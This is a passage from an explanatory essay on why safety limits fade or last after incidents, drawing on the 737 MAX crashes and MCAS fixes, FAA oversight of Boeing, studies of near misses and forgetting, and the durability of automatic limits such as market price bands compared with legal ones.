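The FAA had reason to doubt that this was enough. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the estimate while investigating the aircraft. The FAA let the MAX continue flying because it expected the instructions to keep the risk acceptable until the new software was ready.

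On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor, as the instructions required, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The second crash made it much harder to blame a single airline's maintenance or crew, and it showed that the temporary remedy had failed in use. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries followed. The United States did not ground it until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two flights, and then kept it grounded for 20 months.

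The MAX returned in November 2020 with limits on MCAS. The system now compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It can act only once each time the plane climbs too steeply, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator. The grounding was bound to end, but the changes to MCAS reduced its autonomy and remain in the aircraft.

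The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt with how the FAA had approved the MAX. The FAA delegates much of its inspection work to employees of the manufacturer, and Boeing's managers had pressured some of them. The law gave the FAA more say over who does this work, introduced penalties for interfering with these employees, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

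Later evidence suggests supervision remained weak, at least in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, and found that inadequate FAA surveillance had contributed. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

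The 2020 law mostly concerned design, so a production fault does not prove that it failed. The FAA also responded to the blowout by capping the number of MAX aircraft that Boeing could build each month. It raised the cap from 38 to 42 in October 2025. A month earlier, it had let Boeing resume some of the final safety approvals for new MAX aircraft, which the FAA had reserved for itself since 2019. That restriction on approvals lasted almost six years before the FAA began to relax it, and FAA inspectors continued to issue the approvals every other week.

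### Why caution fades

Research on near misses helps explain why people let a dangerous system continue. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to make decisions about space missions. Those who learned that earlier missions had escaped harm by luck took more risk than those who weren't told this, because they felt the danger was smaller. In another exercise, people judged a manager whose project had narrowly escaped disaster almost as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded.

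The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had a near miss of this kind with the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the motor and landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the plane took off again the next morning without a proper repair.

Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret the event. In a 2012 study, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people relaxed when they thought of an event as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. An investigator's description of an incident may therefore affect how people respond to it.

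Even real damage has a limited effect. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) compared the number of flood insurance policies in US communities before and after large floods. The number rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily until the effect disappeared after about nine years. Communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as a flooded one saw about a third of the increase. Gallagher concludes that people either forget past floods or, like newcomers to a town, never knew much about them.

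A decline that slow would pass the one-year test for a lasting brake. If the effect fell evenly from 9% to nothing over nine years, about eight-ninths would remain after the first year. In the earlier model, the kept share would be two-thirds if floods came every three years and zero if they came every ten. So each incident makes less lasting difference when incidents are rare. AI users' caution may fade much sooner, since programmers' extra care in the experiment seemed to end after one success.

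Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They found that a serious error shifted a company's attention to safety, but the lessons weakened over time as the company returned to other goals, such as innovation. A new error could then start the process again. Cyber insurers similarly relaxed their security checks in profitable years and tightened them after heavy losses from ransomware.

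The best evidence against fading comes from rocket launches. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the worldwide record of orbital launches to compare what organisations learned from earlier successes and failures. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge from failures lasted longer. But unlike most AI agents' mistakes, a failed launch is expensive and public, and usually leads to a thorough investigation. Madsen and Desai also measured whether later launches worked, not whether anyone restricted them. An organisation may use what it learns from a failure to attempt something more ambitious.

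### Equipment, law and attention

These cases suggest that limits last longer when they work without anyone having to remember them. Price bands block trades outside a set range even if traders have forgotten the 2010 flash crash, and MCAS now compares its sensor readings on every flight. Flood insurance, by contrast, lapses unless someone keeps paying for it. The instructions issued after the first MAX crash relied on pilots' attention during an emergency, and they failed within months.

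Legal limits are less reliable than limits built into equipment. Knight was legally required to have checks before each trade, but its checks were inadequate, and the SEC punished it only after the failure. The FAA had legal powers over Boeing but did not find the missing bolts. In both cases the law remained in force but was poorly carried out, so counting surviving laws would overstate how much restraint has lasted.

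Lawmakers can also remove a limit when it becomes expensive. The 2020 aviation law barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for helping pilots prioritise warnings. Two versions of Boeing's MAX lacked such a system and were still awaiting approval. Congress exempted them just before the limit would have applied, but in return required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

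Cost also led the SEC to weaken the consolidated audit trail, a database of stock-market orders that it proposed soon after the Flash Crash so that investigators could reconstruct such events. In March 2026 the SEC let exchanges delete data older than three years and relax processing deadlines, changes estimated to save $50 million to $70 million a year, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The database still exists, but it is less useful for investigating events more than three years old.

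Price bands have caused little disruption by comparison. In the studies that the SEC cited in 2019, more than 90% of the episodes in which a share hit its band ended within five seconds, so most traders lost little. Exchanges also publish quarterly figures on the bands and need the SEC's approval to change them, which makes it hard to weaken them quietly. The bands may have survived because they disrupt little and have a public record, as well as because they are automatic.
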